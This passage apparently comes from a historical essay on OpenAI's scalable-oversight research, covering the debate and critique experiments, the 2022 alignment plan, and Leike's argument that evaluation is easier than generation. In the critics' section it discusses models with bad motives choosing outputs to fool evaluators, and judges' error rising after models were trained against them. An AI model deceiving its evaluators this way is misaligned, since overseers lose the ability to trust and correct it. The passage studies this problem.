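The QuALITY result is also limited as evidence about scalable oversight because the model was usually bluffing, having seen too little of the story to know the answer. The more worrying case is a model that has read the whole story and is trained against a judge who has not. The repaired experiment did not test that case either, since its reward model could read everything. The 2024 study of self-play debate came closer. It trained models with access to the story to persuade a judge without it, but the judge was another language model.

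### What OpenAI built on the results

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, the lead author of the book project, published OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022, two months after the critique paper. They planned to make AI systems follow human intent by training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually having models do alignment research themselves.

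The plan lists the book summarizer, WebGPT and the critiques as examples of the second part. Only the critique experiment had measured whether people judged better with help. The plan describes WebGPT as helping people evaluate factual accuracy, but the result it reports is that people preferred the model's answers to human-written ones on simple questions. OpenAI was also preparing a set of coding tasks that people would find very difficult to evaluate without help.

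The third part went much further than the experiments. OpenAI wanted to hand almost all the intellectual work of alignment research to models and have people shift to reviewing the results. It argued that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with assistance. The critique experiment gives this claim limited support, because its labelers could settle whether a flaw was real by checking a few pages of text, while a mistaken research idea may look sound for years.

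OpenAI acknowledged several weaknesses. Assistance could amplify subtle biases in the assistant, as when an assistant never mentions a particular flaw. The lessons might not apply to future systems if they differed sharply from current ones. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use before alignment is solved.

Leike defended the approach in December 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One of his five reasons was that evaluation is easier than generation, which he considered a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. Another was that the goal was modest, since researchers had to align only a system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than they could. He also stressed that developers must always show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, not just that the situation has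 improved since earlier systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagreed with the plan, which they saw as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote for them, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans.

Other critics questioned Leike's principle. One argued that judging a model's behavior may be easier than producing it, but that judging its motives is a different and harder problem. A model with bad motives may choose outputs to fool the evaluator, which makes even its behavior harder to judge. Leike agreed that motives matter, and thought much depended on whether they came from the reward model, which developers can test extensively, or from an opaque process inside the trained model. He was optimistic about evaluating both the reward model and the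 behavior.

The later programming results illustrate this objection. Judges' error rate rose from 31% to 46% after the model was trained, even though they had the same kind of problem and the same ten minutes as before. How easy an output is to evaluate depends partly on what the model was rewarded for, so evidence from models that were not trained against their judges may not apply to models that were.

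Another critic asked how people would evaluate AI-written philosophy if alignment turned out to depend on philosophical questions. Leike conceded that evaluation is often much harder in philosophy, and he was not sure that it is always easier than generation. He could easily imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that was very hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the most serious risks would require solving many new philosophical problems. The critic replied that even a few would be a big problem, because people might accept wrong answers without noticing.

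A more sympathetic reader agreed with many of Leike's points but thought he had counted expected successes as good news without listing what had not worked well. The experiments produced both kinds of result. For example, critiques helped people find planted flaws, but labels higher in the tree did not improve book summaries.

In 2023 OpenAI set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Its new plan kept AI-assisted evaluation but added research on how models generalize from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't, which was the subject of the weak-to-strong experiments later that year. The plan also included automated searches for problematic behavior. Leike later told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman yet.
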